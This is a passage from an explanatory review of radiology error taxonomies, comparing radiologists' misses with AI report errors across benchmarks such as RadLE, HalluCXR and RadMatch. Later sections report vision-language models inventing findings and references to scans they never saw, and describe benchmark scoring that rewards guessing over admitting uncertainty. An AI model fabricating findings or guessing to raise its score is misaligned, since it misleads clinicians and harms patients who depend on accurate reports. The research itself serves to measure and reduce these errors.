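Evans and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a change in the decision threshold. Someone who expects few cancers requires more evidence before reporting one, and may also stop searching sooner. The threshold seems to be only part of the explanation, however. In the standard ROC model with two normal distributions of equal width, lowering the threshold enough to raise false positives from 20% to 27% would reduce misses from 30% to about 23%, but in their study misses fell to 12%. This estimate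 is rough because it relies on a small difference in false positives among only 50 normal cases.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the readers less careful, so it is unlikely to explain why they missed fewer cancers. A fairer comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

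Expecting abnormalities to be rare may not be enough to make readers miss more of them. Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed chest X-ray experiments in which readers had different expectations about how common abnormalities were. Readers who expected many took longer to decide but were no more accurate.

### The gorilla in the CT scan

Radiologists can also miss things they are not looking for. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, yet 20 of the radiologists (83%) did not notice it.

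According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists who missed the gorilla spent almost six seconds on the five slices that contained it, and their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds. Wu and Wolfe classify most of these misses as recognition errors rather than failures to look in the right place. These misses are examples of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white spots, which the gorilla did not resemble.

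Some radiologists object to the gorilla experiment because gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a radiologist checking for pneumonia knows that the patient might also have cancer. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic experiment. Fifty radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% did not report the mass and 30% did not report the swollen nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, away from where nodules occur, so Kim and Mansfield's "location" category would also fit this miss.

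Hults and colleagues nevertheless doubt that all such misses are inattentional blindness. Radiologists know that they should watch for incidental findings, so they may be dividing their attention between expected targets instead of overlooking something wholly unexpected. The distinction could matter for prevention because people with better sustained attention make fewer satisfaction-of-search errors, but a review of 38 articles found little connection between cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. Hiring more attentive radiologists would therefore probably not reduce misses caused by inattentional blindness.

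### Remedies that researchers have tested

Eye tracking can help correct readers' errors as well as explain them. In 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed readers of chest X-rays where they had looked longest and let them read the images again. Van De Luecht and Reed report that this feedback improved overall performance by 16%. The feedback directs readers back to places where they had already looked, so it could correct recognition and decision errors but not search errors.

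Feedback about where people have *not* looked has been less successful. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) reports six experiments in which 109 people searched for a faint colored shape. Five used outdoor scenes, and one used textures that imitate a mammogram. In the first three, observers could press a key to highlight the areas they had or had not looked at. In the fourth, a gray mask covered each area until the observer looked there. In the last two, observers gave an answer, then saw the ten areas they had looked at the least and could change it.

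The feedback did not improve accuracy in the first four experiments, and the mask made people slower. In the fifth, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from 0.66 to 0.79. But the benefit disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with targets in half of the images instead of a quarter. The feedback had also highlighted the target's location in only about 8% of the trials with a target, and observers did no better on those trials. Drew and Williams concluded that the positive result was probably a false positive. Their feedback could help only with search errors, and their observers were not reading medical scans, so these results do not contradict those of Kundel and colleagues.

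Training in systematic search has also had disappointing results. In a trial that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, it led readers to cover more of each chest X-ray but did not improve their sensitivity. Greater coverage may be more useful on CT. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research, notes that experts looked at less of an X-ray than novices did, while in one CT study the better performers covered more of the scan. Another approach is to show observers an image one segment at a time. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search accuracy* (2025) reports that this improved accuracy.

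Tools that highlight parts of an image have not reliably reduced satisfaction of search. Adamo and colleagues report that injecting a contrast dye, which makes some tissues stand out, increased these errors, perhaps because it drew attention away from the rest of the image. Computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas, made no difference in one study. Removing each target after the observer found it helped in the laboratory, but researchers still need to test a version with radiologists. Radiologists reading mammograms were about 15% faster and 6% more accurate when they switched between a woman's current and earlier images at the same place on the screen than when they viewed the images side by side.

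To counter the prevalence effect, researchers have tried making targets seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments that simulated breast screening and added fake targets to the images. In the second experiment, participants found more targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, to a rate the researchers considered too high for real screening. The participants had lowered their decision threshold, so they made fewer errors of omission but more errors of commission.

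## How have the radiologists' categories been adapted for AI systems?

Kim and Mansfield's twelve types mix descriptions of an error with explanations of its cause. Researchers who adapted the radiologists' categories for AI have mostly separated the two. Some read the text that a model generates while it works on a case and try to find where the reasoning failed. Others record only the differences between the model's finished report and a reference report, usually so that software can do the same for thousands of reports.

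### The taxonomy in Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, from September 2025, contains the closest adaptation of Kim and Mansfield's types. Two radiologists chose 50 difficult cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays), each with one diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models named the most specific diagnosis they could. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

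The board-certified radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. Among the models, GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro had outscored the trainees on the same cases. It scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API with more reasoning switched on.

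To understand the failures, radiologists and cognitive psychologists read the models' reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. They classified the errors as perceptual, interpretive or communication, and added four cognitive biases as "modifiers" that may influence an error. The examples below all come from GPT-5.

| Category | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
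| Perceptual | Under-detection | The model does not mention a visible abnormality | GPT-5 missed a ureterocele, where the lower end of the ureter balloons into the bladder |
| Perceptual | Over-detection | The model confidently reports an abnormality that the image does not show | On the same image, it reported many cysts in two normal kidneys |
| Perceptual | Mislocalization | The model recognizes an abnormality but puts it in the wrong place | It placed a parasitic cyst in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, but not in the right atrium of the heart |
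| Interpretive | Misinterpretation or misattribution | The model describes a feature correctly but draws the wrong conclusion | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, not a dislocation between the collarbone and the shoulder blade |
| Interpretive | Incomplete reasoning or premature closure | The model accepts a diagnosis without weighing alternatives | It noticed damage in one part of the brainstem, named a disease of that part and missed Joubert syndrome, an inherited disorder |
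| Communication | Findings-summary discordance | The model's conclusion contradicts its own observations | It described signs of overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |
| Bias modifier | Confirmation or anchoring bias | The model returns to its first idea despite contrary evidence | It briefly recognized an underdeveloped thigh bone but settled on its first diagnosis, a hip disorder |
| Bias modifier | Availability bias | The model favors diagnoses that are probably common in its training data | It diagnosed unusual blood-vessel disorders as pneumonia or a clot in the lung |
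| Bias modifier | Inattentional bias | The model neglects a relevant part of the image | It concentrated on a misleading dark area in the spleen and overlooked a shrunken liver |
| Bias modifier | Framing effect | The wording of the prompt steers the diagnosis | It found two abnormal connections between foot bones but reported one, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis |

RadLE's under-detection and over-detection correspond to Kim and Mansfield's under-reading and over-reading, and its misinterpretation corresponds to faulty reasoning. The RadLE team dropped errors of technique, complications, errors due to the clinical history and failures of communication between physicians. The models could not make these errors because they received only one image, without a history or earlier scans, and did not communicate with physicians. Kim and Mansfield's "prior examination" and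 "satisfaction of report" have no counterpart for the same reason. The shorter list suits this test but not AI in general, since a hospital system that reads a patient's history and old reports could make errors in using them.

Satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes a radiologist miss another, also has no category of its own. A test with one correct diagnosis per image is badly suited to detecting this error in a model.

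Mislocalization is an addition to the twelve types. The meaning of over-detection has also changed. Onder and colleagues classify over-reading as interpretive, whereas the RadLE team classifies over-detection as perceptual and applies it to findings with no visible basis, such as the cysts GPT-5 reported in normal kidneys. The radiologists' list had no type for such findings. But calling them perceptual errors suggests that GPT-5 mistook something in the image for cysts, when it may instead have produced the word "cysts" without using the image.

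The "communication" category has changed even more. Kim and Mansfield used it for correct reports that did not reach the clinician, but in the RadLE taxonomy it covers model outputs that contradict themselves.

The evidence for this taxonomy is a qualitative reading of the traces. The RadLE team describes under-detection as prevalent but gives no counts for any type of error. It reached its categories by consensus and doesn't report how often raters working independently would agree. Some of its examples could easily be classified differently. The overlooked liver is an under-detection as well as a sign of inattentional bias. The heart lies within the mediastinum, so GPT-5's description of the cyst was imprecise but not false. When GPT-5 reported only one of the two abnormal connections in the foot, it was doing roughly what the prompt required.

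The team also cautions that the bias labels describe tendencies in the text and do not establish mechanisms. Whether the labels are justified depends on evidence from inside the models. The text also varies between runs, so an error in one trace might not appear in the next. Over three runs, GPT-5's scores on the same cases had an average weighted kappa of 0.64.

The mix of errors may also change as models improve. In one appendicitis case, GPT-5 failed to identify the appendix reliably and went back and forth between other bowel diseases. Datta and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described it as dilated and fluid-filled, and ruled out five similar conditions before giving the correct diagnosis.

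### Taxonomies for scoring reports

Researchers who score large numbers of reports usually leave out the reasons for errors. In the ReXVal dataset of 2023, Yu and colleagues gave six radiologists six categories for comparing a candidate report with a reference report:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a finding in the wrong location
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference report does not mention
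- an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

The first three of the six categories are errors of commission, omission and localization. The radiologists also marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that several later scoring methods adopted the six categories.

The category for unsupported comparisons covers AI models' references to earlier scans that do not exist. Radiologists had little reason to classify this error, since those in Kim and Mansfield's study mentioned too little about earlier scans because they failed to consult them. Models probably learn to make such comparisons from their training reports, in which radiologists routinely compare a new image with an old one.

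In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for other differences between human and AI errors. They studied radiologists' annotations of AI-written reports, asked radiologists about human errors, and drew up twelve types of error for a program to insert into chest X-ray reports. Most content errors, such as false findings, wrong locations and wrong measurements, appear on both the human and AI lists. The lists differ mainly in language. The AI list includes repeated sentences and contradictions, while the human list includes typing errors and confusion between words that sound alike, such as "know" for "no".

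*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) adds a category with no close human equivalent, "image ignored", for answers with no evidence that the model tried to interpret the image. Two radiologists took the answers with the worst image descriptions and sorted them into five types, with "image ignored" separate from "lesion missed". The distinction is useful because better detection of small lesions would not help a model that makes no use of the image. But the radiologists could judge only from the text, so they could miss cases where a model ignored the image but wrote as if it had examined it.

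Li and colleagues consider the six ReXVal categories too coarse. None clearly covers a wrong measurement, misplaced certainty or a contradiction within a report, yet a radiologist who reports an 8-centimeter tumor as 4 centimeters could change the patient's treatment.

Two newer methods treat such errors as wrong attributes of a finding. In CRIMSON, Baharoon and colleagues separate false findings and missing findings from eight kinds of attribute error:

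- location or side
- severity or extent
- shape and other descriptive features
- measurements
- certainty
- underinterpretation of a diagnosis
- overinterpretation of a diagnosis
- change over time

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract every finding from a draft report and a reference report, then matches findings that describe the same abnormality in the same organ. It uses rules and a language model to compare each matched pair on ten attributes, and classifies the match as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Unmatched findings are classified as missing if they come from the reference report and spurious if they come from the draft.

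Unlike CRIMSON, RadMatch includes normal findings, which matters for errors that don't fit neatly into either omission or commission. Suppose that the draft in the running example had stated "no lung nodule" instead of leaving the nodule out. This would be an omission, because the report lacks a finding that the image shows, and also a commission, because the image does not support the denial. RadMatch records such a denial as one error, an inverted status, and Rao and colleagues have a separate type for it, "false negation". CRIMSON extracts only abnormal findings, so it gives the same penalty whether the report denies the nodule or doesn't mention it. A physician might react to the two errors differently, since a report that doesn't mention a nodule leaves open whether anyone checked for one.

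### Counting the errors in one draft

In the running example, the X-ray shows a left pleural effusion and a nodule in the right upper lung, while the draft describes a right pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. The table below applies four schemes to this example. The last, RadFact, is an older method that splits two reports into short statements and checks whether each report supports the statements in the other.

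| Scheme | Enlarged heart | Missing nodule | Effusion on the wrong side | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | False finding | Omitted finding | Wrong location | 3 |
| CRIMSON | False finding | Missing finding | Attribute error | 3 |
| RadMatch | Spurious | Missing | Incorrect match | 3 |
| RadFact | Unsupported statement in the draft | Unsupported statement in the reference report | One unsupported statement in each report | 4 |

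RadFact has no category for location. If the reference report describes a left pleural effusion and the draft places it on the right, RadFact counts a commission, because the reference does not support the draft's finding, and an omission, because the draft does not support the reference's finding. The other three schemes count the misplaced effusion as one error of localization.

RadMatch can also produce the higher count. It counts a finding on the wrong side or in another part of the same organ as one error, but Corbière and colleagues treat a finding in another organ as a different finding, so it counts as two. If the draft had placed the fluid around the heart instead of around the wrong lung, the reference effusion would be missing, the fluid around the heart would be spurious, and the draft would have four errors.

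Even when RadMatch counts the effusion once, the summary may not show what kind of error it was. Corbière and colleagues count clinically significant errors on the reference side as misses and those on the draft side as false findings. An incorrect match for a significant reference finding counts as a miss. If all three findings in the example are significant, the summary shows two misses and one false finding, but not that the model put an effusion on the wrong side. The full record includes that information.

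The better count depends on what the model did. If it detected the left effusion but wrote "right", it made one mistake, which a radiologist could correct by changing one word. But it might have missed the left effusion and written "right pleural effusion" because the phrase is common in reports. In that case, it made an omission and a commission that together look like a localization error. The draft is the same either way, so any scoring rule has to be based on an assumption about which happened. The assumption matters because CRIMSON's score for this draft would be much lower if it counted two errors instead of one.

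### Agreement between radiologists

Corbière and colleagues tested how much radiologists agree on such categories. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 chest and abdominal CT reports three times, inserting up to seven errors per version. Two radiologists from a group of four then compared each of the 300 versions with the original, without knowing which errors the model had inserted.

In these 600 readings, the radiologists logged 1,582 errors. False findings made up 57%, errors of certainty 14% and omissions 9%. Wrong locations, severities, measurements, comparisons and descriptions each made up between 2% and 6%.

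These shares do not measure how often AI systems make each type of error, because nearly all the errors were planted. In 32 readings of the 16 versions without planted errors, the radiologists logged only three errors. Corbière and colleagues also chose the mix of error types in advance, and gave normal scans false findings instead of omissions. The 57% share for false findings largely results from the study's design, as does the tiny share for over-reading in Kim and Mansfield's sample.

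The planted errors do allow an estimate of how many the radiologists noticed. The language model inserted 1,072 errors and each version was read twice, so the radiologists had 2,144 chances to log a planted error. If almost all the errors they logged were planted, they did so about 74% of the time. They may have noticed some of the others and decided they were not errors. Even so, this suggests that a single radiologist's annotations are an incomplete record of the errors in a report.

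Corbière and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the reports in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Agreement between radiologists was 0.69 for the total number of errors. It was 0.82 for false findings, 0.66 for both omissions and locations, and 0.59 for certainty. The figure for locations is uncertain because the number of location errors varied between versions in only 20 of the 100 studies.

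The six radiologists who annotated ReXVal seem to have agreed less about categories. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between pairs of them (Pearson's r, which is also 1 for perfect agreement) for each of the four methods that had picked the candidate reports. For clinically significant errors, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.55 for false findings, from 0.41 to 0.45 for omissions and from 0.23 to 0.42 for locations. Yet the radiologists agreed closely on the total number of errors per report, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81. Some of this difference may be statistical, since the two measures differ and a category with few errors tends to give a low correlation.

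Categories were harder to agree on in ReXVal, perhaps also because its candidate reports came from other patients' records and could differ from the reference report in almost every sentence. A radiologist who read "right effusion" in one report and "left effusion" in the other had to decide whether this was one misplaced finding or two unrelated ones. In the CT study, each version was an edited copy of the original, so its errors were separate changes that a reader could find one by one.

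The raters in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* looked only for errors visible in the text of a report. They used "omission" to mean a mismatch between the description of the image and the conclusion, such as a finding that the conclusion leaves out. The categories exclude findings that are missing from the whole report, which is the kind of miss that radiologists have studied most. Agreement on these categories therefore cannot show whether raters would agree about such misses.

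### Weighting errors by harm

A count of errors gives the same weight to a missed collapsed lung and a missed harmless calcification. *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by defining twelve types of error and rating each one, with physicians, as low, medium or high risk. It uses the ratings to score three models on 685 expert-annotated chest X-rays.

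Rating errors by type is simple, but the harm from an omission also depends on the missing finding and the patient. Baharoon and colleagues therefore weight each finding from 1 for an urgent one to 0 for an expected or benign one. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but can count as a finding that requires action in a 25-year-old. The scoring of attribute errors also depends on their consequences. Placing a finding in the wrong lung lowers the score, while describing its position within the same lobe as "apical" instead of "lateral" does not.

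Corbière and colleagues extend the idea to normal findings. If a physician orders a scan to look for a clot in the lungs, a report that does not mention whether there is one has a critical omission, even when the scan shows no clot. If the scan was ordered for another purpose, the same omission might not be an error. What a report should include therefore depends on the physician's question as well as the image.

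Weighting errors seems to bring scores closer to radiologists' judgments. Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON's error counts with the number of significant errors that the ReXVal radiologists had marked. Kendall's tau was between 0.72 and 0.74 for plain counts and between 0.77 and 0.80 for weighted ones. They also report that CRIMSON ranked the candidate reports as three radiologists did in all 30 cases of a test called RadJudge, while the next best method did so in 10. But they designed RadJudge around the same principles as CRIMSON, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

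Radiologists also agree least about harm. In the CT study, agreement on the number of significant errors was 0.40, compared with 0.69 for all errors. Corbière and colleagues had intended every planted error to be significant, but the radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they logged to be significant. They considered 71% of the false findings insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. In three other reviews, radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted but kept only 75 of its 100 "significant" labels. They saw each decision before judging it, which probably raised both figures.

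Corbière and colleagues then used RadMatch to score real drafts from 23 models, which show the natural mix of errors better than the planted errors do. On one set of chest CT scans, the best model made 1.67 significant errors per report, of which 1.29 were findings it missed or got wrong and 0.38 were unsupported claims. Most of the other CT models did worse than a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. The only errors in such a report are omissions and false denials, whereas these models reported more unsupported findings than real ones.

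Sorting errors did not make the overall score more accurate, however. Corbière and colleagues also asked the same language model to count significant errors in a single step, without extracting or matching findings. Its counts agreed with those of the ReXVal radiologists about as well as RadMatch's did (0.81 for the single step and 0.79 for RadMatch). On total errors in the CT reports, the single-step count agreed better (0.66 compared with 0.53). The longer procedure lets a radiologist trace each error to a pair of findings and dispute it, and lets a developer see whether a model mainly misses findings or reports unsupported ones.

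## Why do models report findings that are not there?

Most of the CT models that Corbière and colleagues scored reported more unsupported findings than real ones. Such errors of commission can arise in at least two ways. A model may misread something in the image, as a radiologist might mistake a blood vessel for a nodule, or it may report a finding that nothing in the image suggested. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) name both errors in *Med-StepBench*, a test built on PET/CT scans, which show where tissue absorbs a radioactive tracer. A "phantom lesion" is normal uptake or an imaging artifact that the model reports as disease. In "lesion fabrication", the model reports a lesion where doctors marked none. Nguyen, Le and colleagues attribute fabrication to training data full of lesions or to a general bias toward abnormality. Most explanations of AI errors of commission concern fabrication,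 although a finished report seldom shows which of the two errors occurred.

### How often models invent findings

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared six models on 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. Each model received three requests about each X-ray: describe all visible findings, say whether one named finding is present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). This produced 15,408 answers.

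A program searched each answer for 12 kinds of abnormality, allowing for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared its findings with labels that other software had extracted from the radiologist's report. For five of the models, Gemini then read the answers alongside the labels and the report and sorted the errors into eight types. Wang and Li used the sixth model, GPT-5.1, as a second judge, so for its answers they counted only the fabrications and omissions that the program found.

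Wang and Li call all eight types of error hallucinations, including omissions. By this definition, the program found hallucinations in 62% to 82% of answers, depending on the model. Of the 44,888 separate errors, 50.3% were fabrications, 30.2% were omissions and 2.9% were localization errors. The rest were mostly faulty reasoning, wrong severity, invented details and stock phrases. Without GPT-5.1, the share of fabrications falls to 46.8%.

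The last column of the table covers X-rays whose labels list no abnormality. A model has nothing to omit on these, so every error the program finds is a fabrication.

| Model | Fabrications | Omissions | Answers about normal X-rays with an invented finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6,143 | 1,061 | 89% |
| InternVL2 | 4,309 | 2,618 | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,039 | 1,303 | 54% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,430 | 2,860 | 43% |
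| LLaVA-NeXT | 2,845 | 2,864 | 69% |
| BiomedCLIP | 1,794 | 2,836 | 8% |

BiomedCLIP, which fabricated least, is the only one of the six models that does not write free text. It compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports those that match closely enough. Its low figure fits the idea that fabrication comes with writing free text, but a high threshold for a match would also produce few fabrications and many omissions.

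The models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. Fabrication rates were highest for lung opacity (30%), pleural effusion (28%) and an enlarged heart (24%). Omission rates were highest for a widened central chest (80%), fractures (75%) and pneumothorax, or collapsed lung (71%). The draft in the running example follows the same pattern, with an invented enlarged heart and a missing nodule.

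These figures may overstate the models' errors. The labels come from radiologists' reports, so a model that describes a real abnormality the radiologist did not mention is counted as having invented it. "Lung opacity" is also a broad term that covers pneumonia, edema and several other labels, so some of the opacities counted as invented may be real abnormalities labeled under another name. Only 18 of the X-rays had a label for a fracture, and Wang and Li warn that labeling errors may inflate the omission rates for such rare findings.

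Asking for a differential diagnosis also encourages models to speculate. Between 96% and 99% of the text-writing models' answers to this request contained an error, and answers to it accounted for 45% of the fabrications by the five models that Gemini judged. When a physician lists three possible causes of a shadow without claiming that the patient has them all, a program that recognizes negation but not uncertainty may count each one as a finding.

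Gemini also often flagged correct answers as wrong. Wang and Li checked 210 of its judgments by hand and found 38 answers with no error, 34 of which Gemini had flagged. The program's results matched theirs much better. The overall error rates are therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type, which includes the 50.3% figure for fabrications.

Finally, the age of the models does not explain the fabrications. The two newer commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, made 5.8 and 3.1 fabrications for each omission, while none of the four older models made more than 1.7. Those four date from 2024 or earlier, and three of them are small models that Wang and Li ran at reduced numerical precision.

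### Answering without the image

By Bayes' rule, a radiologist needs less evidence to report a common finding than a rare one. This preference for common findings is a fault only when it outweighs the evidence in the image. Training could have that effect on a model, because a model that learns to predict the next word of a report can often do so from the previous words alone.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping a question the same and changing the X-ray. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems with openly available weights. Five were VLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier with no language model. When a system answered a question about a finding correctly, they swapped in an X-ray from another patient, either one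 who matched the first patient on that finding or one who did not. A system that relies on the finding should change its answer only when the two patients differ on it.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, answered yes whichever X-ray it received. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one where the finding differed and 13.6% when the finding stayed the same, so its answers did not follow the finding. The other three VLMs used the image only in part. They changed 22% to 26% of their correct answers when the finding stayed the same and 48% to 54% when it differed, so they kept about half of the answers that the swap had made wrong.

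Benchmark scores can hide a model's tendency to report findings that are not there. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, more than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral-Small-4-119B. It answers yes to most questions, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present and a model that always answered yes would score 100%.

On questions that required the image, Gemma-4-26B, the best VLM, did use it, beating the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cases where the right answer is yes and the accuracy on cases where it is no). But when asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray, neither Gemma-4-26B nor Qwen3-VL-32B had a significantly higher balanced accuracy than the text-only model.

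Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three VLMs that used the image changed 18% to 34% of their correct answers. Two radiologists who took a similar test on fewer cases changed 38% and 13% of theirs. Evidence for a finding often extends beyond the marked area, so an unchanged answer does not prove that a system ignored the image.

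Habits of language cannot be the whole explanation, either. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, these three VLMs never answered yes. If the wording of the question were enough to produce a false finding, the models should have answered yes for these images too. They may have recognized that the cat was not an X-ray. Still, their false findings seem to depend on something in a real chest X-ray, perhaps the tubes and other equipment often visible in X-rays of seriously ill patients.

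Other evidence suggests that text can override an image. Nguyen and colleagues found that plausible but false explanations made VLMs hallucinate more about PET/CT scans, even when the scans contradicted the explanations.

Language models seem to invent much less when they work from text. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model transferred existing radiology reports into standard templates. Trainee radiologists found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Among the 100 reports with the lowest scores, the main error was incomplete transcription in 63 and fabrication in only 4. This suggests that the rate of invention depends on the task, but it does not prove that working from images causes models to invent findings, because transferring a report is also much easier than reading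 an X-ray.

### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

The clearest example of a habit learned from reports is a reference to an earlier scan that the model never received. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how models learn it. One report in its data describes a pneumothorax as "new from prior exam" in a patient whose doctors had drained fluid from around the lung. The radiologist could compare two X-rays. A model that trains on only the later one can learn that "new" often appears beside "pneumothorax", but it can't see that the pneumothorax was absent from the earlier X-ray.

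Phrases that compare a scan with an earlier one are very common in radiology reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, found at least one of 18 words that suggest a comparison, such as "unchanged" or "stable", in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports. The true share of reports with comparisons is somewhat lower, because this count includes phrases like "bony changes", which do not refer to an earlier scan.

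Ramesh and colleagues used software to delete mentions of earlier scans from radiology reports, then retrained a system that assembles reports from existing sentences. In the best setting, the similarity between its reports and reference reports without comparisons to earlier scans rose only from 0.229 to 0.235. But such a system can hardly mention an earlier scan if none of its stored sentences does, so the deletions should remove nearly all of these errors.

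Models that write their own sentences are a harder test. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with a VLM that referred to earlier scans in 52% of its reports, averaging 1.34 such lines per report. They had GPT-4 remove these references from 19,806 training reports and trained the model further on the edited versions. The average fell only to 1.28 lines.

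GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans from the training reports, leaving about 1.17 lines with such references per edited report, so the retrained model mentioned earlier scans about as often as those reports did. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem, but this result looks more like evidence that models reproduce such references from their training data than that cleaner data would not help.

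Their more successful method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of reports. It makes the edited version more probable and the original less so, relative to the model's starting point. They could also give less weight to lines unrelated to earlier scans. With half weight on those lines, the method cut the average number of lines that referred to earlier scans by 79%, to 0.28 per report. However, expert readers found major errors in 85% of this model's reports, compared with 64% for the original model. Two other weightings reduced the average to 0.39 and 0.42 lines, with major errors in 70% and 64% of reports. The experts read only 33 cases, so the differences in error rates are imprecise.

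Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, object that deleting comparisons from training data also removes a useful skill, because a model given an earlier scan should be able to describe what has changed. They instead adjust the model's internal activations while it writes. They recorded these activations for pairs of reports, one with historical references and one without, and had a language model sort the differences into classes such as "improved" and "worsened". They then combined the main direction of each class into one vector, which shifts the activations away from historical language. Users can switch the vector off when an earlier scan is available.

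On MIMIC-CXR, the method reduced a score for historical references by 20%, from 0.237 to 0.189. Macro-F1, which measures how well the reports identified findings, rose from 0.224 to 0.321, as one would expect if the habit had been displacing information from the image. The method worked in BiomedGPT, but LLaVA-Med, which handles images differently, was harder to steer.

Kang and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the model the missing earlier studies (up to two, when these existed) and the reason for the examination. Invented comparisons fell by 12.2% in the findings section and 18.0% in the conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues achieved a larger reduction, although the two teams used different measures. Supplying the missing information preserves the model's ability to make real comparisons.

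### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more general explanation. They use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, which excludes omissions.

The first part of their argument concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. They prove that a model that fits its training text well will still make errors, even if the text contains none. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, then

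error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term m is the share of statements that a classifier built from the model gets wrong in an even mix of valid statements and errors. The classifier treats a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and it is usually small after this stage of training.

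A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If the date never appeared in training, the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, so m approaches 1/2 and the lower bound on the error rate approaches 1. A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would fit the training text badly.

References to scans the model has not seen fit this argument well. A single X-ray does not show whether an opacity is new, so the model cannot predict the word "new" from the image, just as it cannot predict a birthday it has never learned. But a model that imitates radiologists' reports will still use the word.

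The second part explains why hallucinations survive later training. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted L points for a wrong answer, guessing would score better only when p exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

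*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer many more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, adds that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

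In radiology, the incentive to guess depends on how researchers score the answers. RadLE deducts nothing for wrong diagnoses, so a guess can only raise a model's score. CRIMSON and RadMatch count false findings against a model, so developers who chose models by those scores would have less reason to reward guesses. Rewards for guessing are therefore a plausible cause of fabrication in general-purpose models that developers tune for exam-style benchmarks. For models that learn mainly from radiology reports, imitation of those reports seems the more likely cause.

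### Why radiologists' records contain so few false alarms
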